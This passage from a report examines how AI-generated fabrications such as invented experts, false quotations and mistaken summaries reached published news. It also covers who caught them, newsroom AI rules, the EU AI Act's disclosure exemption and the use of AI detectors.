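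Invented experts can get past a reporter who does not use AI. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, investigated an expert whom news outlets had quoted more than 30 times in recent months. She supposedly practised in Cyprus and advised a company that sells painting kits, but there was no trace of her practice online. Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with sources, removed her profile after her details proved false. Editors could have matched her quotations to the original emails, because somebody did send them, but the outlets had not checked whether she existed.

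Fabrications can continue when a site doesn't answer complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) tried to reach News-USA Today about the five invented EFF experts and got no answer. According to Techdirt, the site then published another article quoting an invented EFF executive director.

Some AI errors arise after the newsroom has finished its work. In December 2024, Apple devices displayed an AI-generated notification with a false report, wrongly attributed to BBC News, that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC's editors did not see the summary before readers did. BBC reporting brought the error to light, and Nieman Lab says Apple suspended the notifications the following month.

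### Who noticed, and what incidents can't show

In most of these cases an outsider found the error: a reader, a rival publication, or the person or organisation misrepresented. Sometimes the first clue was a payment request. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist when the name on an invoice did not match the byline, and Wired became suspicious of a freelancer who asked for payment in an unusual way.

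A few editors stopped AI text before publication, usually by checking something outside the article. The Toronto magazine The Grind asked writers about their sources, received some fake telephone numbers and came to suspect that AI had written seven of its commissioned articles. An editor at Türkiye Today asked a would-be contributor for a video call, and he refused. Canadian outlets had already published him more than two dozen times. The editor of Policy Options, one of those outlets, had trusted his earlier bylines and described "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential".

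Incident lists don't show what share of AI errors editors catch. Suppose one newspaper catches 95 of 100 drafts with invented quotations and another catches 5 of 10. Each publishes the five it missed and appears in the list five times, although their catch rates are 95% and 50%. The lists also over-represent famous outlets, which have more readers looking for mistakes, and they omit errors that nobody has noticed.

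Research on scientific publishing gives a rough catch rate. Peer reviewers, journal staff and the scientists themselves removed only about 15% of the invented references in the biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues studied. News editors work differently, but an invented reference should be easier to check than an invented quote, because anyone can search for the title.

### Can people spot errors in fluent text?

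Experiments on ordinary readers often test whether they can tell who wrote a text, not whether they can find mistakes in it. Russell and colleagues cite research showing that readers rarely recognise AI writing without cues and experience. In an earlier study, three members of the team found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can identify AI text accurately. That skill would help an editor enforce a ban on AI, but it would be less useful for catching factual errors, such as a council vote reported as 8 to 3 when the real count was 7 to 4.

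Labelling a text as AI-written makes it seem less credible to readers, but often doesn't make it less persuasive. A general label also covers the whole text, both true and false sentences, so readers can't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

For journalists and editors, the evidence comes mainly from incidents and audits, and it suggests that knowing about hallucination is not enough to prevent errors. The Ars Technica reporter covered AI, and Rosenbaum was writing a book about it. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who writes a blog about journalism, relied on AI summaries of reports. An NRC journalist found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 posts. These cases don't show that warnings are useless, because people who write about AI may also use it more and attract more attention when they make mistakes.

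Editing can even remove clues that an article is unreliable. The journal Science published an article by somebody impersonating the freelance journalist Caroline Williams. The real Williams, who saw the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. During those rounds, the editors did not discover that the author was an impostor or that two of the quotations had appeared in other writers' stories.

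Visible sources help only if somebody has time to read them. Journalists in the BBC/EBU audit sometimes needed several hours to check a single AI answer. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a site where one person was producing more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to research, write and check each story.

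Some published mistakes suggest that nobody read the final version closely. The Telegraph ran what appeared to be a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings in the middle of an article about Donald Trump and China. Columbia Journalism Review found that news roundups made with an AI tool at the Sacramento Bee had mixed up the days of the week. An editor with more time, or one who read the text at all, would probably have caught these errors. It is much less clear that more time would help an editor catch a fluent false quotation, unless they used it to look up the original.

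To separate these effects, researchers could give working editors news drafts with planted errors. One group would get a warning, another would get links to the sources, and a third would get more time. The share of planted errors each group found would be its true catch rate.

### Newsroom rules

Many outlets have written or tightened rules on AI, often after an incident. The rules deal with different problems, and each has gaps.

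| Rule | Outlets | What it could prevent | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporters must take anything they attribute to a named source directly from interviews, transcripts, statements or documents | Ars Technica | Invented or reworded quotations | Fake experts who supply real statements |
| AI may not write articles, at least without special approval | Financial Times, Sydney Morning Herald, Berlingske | AI-drafted articles | AI use that a writer does not declare |
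| A journalist must review any work that includes AI material | Wall Street Journal | Errors the reviewer recognises or looks up | Errors that sound right |
| Editors must meet or speak to new contributors | Ottawa Citizen, Science | Invented and impersonated authors | Real authors who rely on AI |
| Bought-in content must meet the paper's own standards and carry a label | Chicago Sun-Times | Unreviewed supplements | Errors that survive the review |

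The Ars Technica rule is the strictest on quotations. It forbids reporters to use AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Reporters must work from the original, so they don't have to remember to go back and check it. The rule also slows them down, because AI is especially convenient for finding quotations in long documents.

Staff and contributors do not always follow publishers' AI rules. Ars Technica, Berlingske and King Features all had AI policies before their incidents. The Danish newspaper Politiken required human approval for AI-generated fact boxes, but in May 2025 it published one that nobody had checked, with false claims about an author's books and prizes. Somebody had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive. The Australian site Crikey banned AI but had not sent its guidelines to a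 contributor who used ChatGPT for proofreading and phrasing.

Outlets also disagree about what counts as a breach. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a disclaimer to a Harvard professor's opinion piece because he had used AI to condense his draft. The Wall Street Journal defended an investor who had used AI to write his column, saying it expressed his genuine opinion. The dispute was about authorship, so a column can meet either paper's standard and still contain a wrong figure.

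None of the outlets in Press Gazette's list reports having tested whether its new rule reduces errors. In the most relevant trial, an author had to match every sourced claim to an exact quotation before publishing. The result supports checking claims against the original source, but the trial involved one writer and one draft.

### The European disclosure exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure when AI has generated text on matters of public interest, but an exemption covers much of the news. Yu and colleagues explain that it applies when the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI draft without a label if an editor checks and approves it.

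There is a reasonable case for this exemption. If every article that involved AI carried the same label, readers could not tell reviewed articles from unreviewed ones, and publishers would have less reason to pay for review. It also leaves someone to hold responsible when an article is wrong.

The exemption's weakness is that it depends on whether a review took place, regardless of how many errors the review found. CNET's stories would probably have met both conditions because its editors had worked on every draft, yet more than half of the stories needed correction. Yu and colleagues add that an editor can't judge sources that a reporter's AI tool never returned. They distinguish formal responsibility from meaningful oversight, which requires the ability to inspect and influence the decisions that shape an article. They note that the Council of Europe calls for editorial oversight of both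 AI text and the process that produces it.

### Using AI to find the problems

AI tools have also helped expose AI use, but in the following cases only after publication. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, credits the detector with revealing AI text at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Pangram rated the professor's Financial Times piece as 79% AI and the investor's column as 100% AI. Both men had used AI, though the investor denied that it had written the whole piece. In the Netherlands, a novelist noticed that Harper's Bazaar had misdescribed his book. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and got a similar answer, and the publisher later admitted that AI had written the article.

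An editor could run the same software before publication. In the November 2026 test, Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on 97.6% of the 1,000 articles, so a newsroom might not need a specialised detector. But both are AI systems and could make the same mistakes. Some editors remain sceptical, including the opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, who had published the fake columnist and said that detectors "aren't very reliable".

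An AI detector can help an editor decide which articles to check first, though it does not identify false claims. If the error rates from the hand check held for the whole newspaper audit, about 2 in every 100 articles would be AI-generated with a false claim, and between 4 and 5 would be human-written with one. Leaving mixed articles aside, an editor who rechecked only the 5% of articles labelled AI-generated would cover about a third of all articles with false claims.
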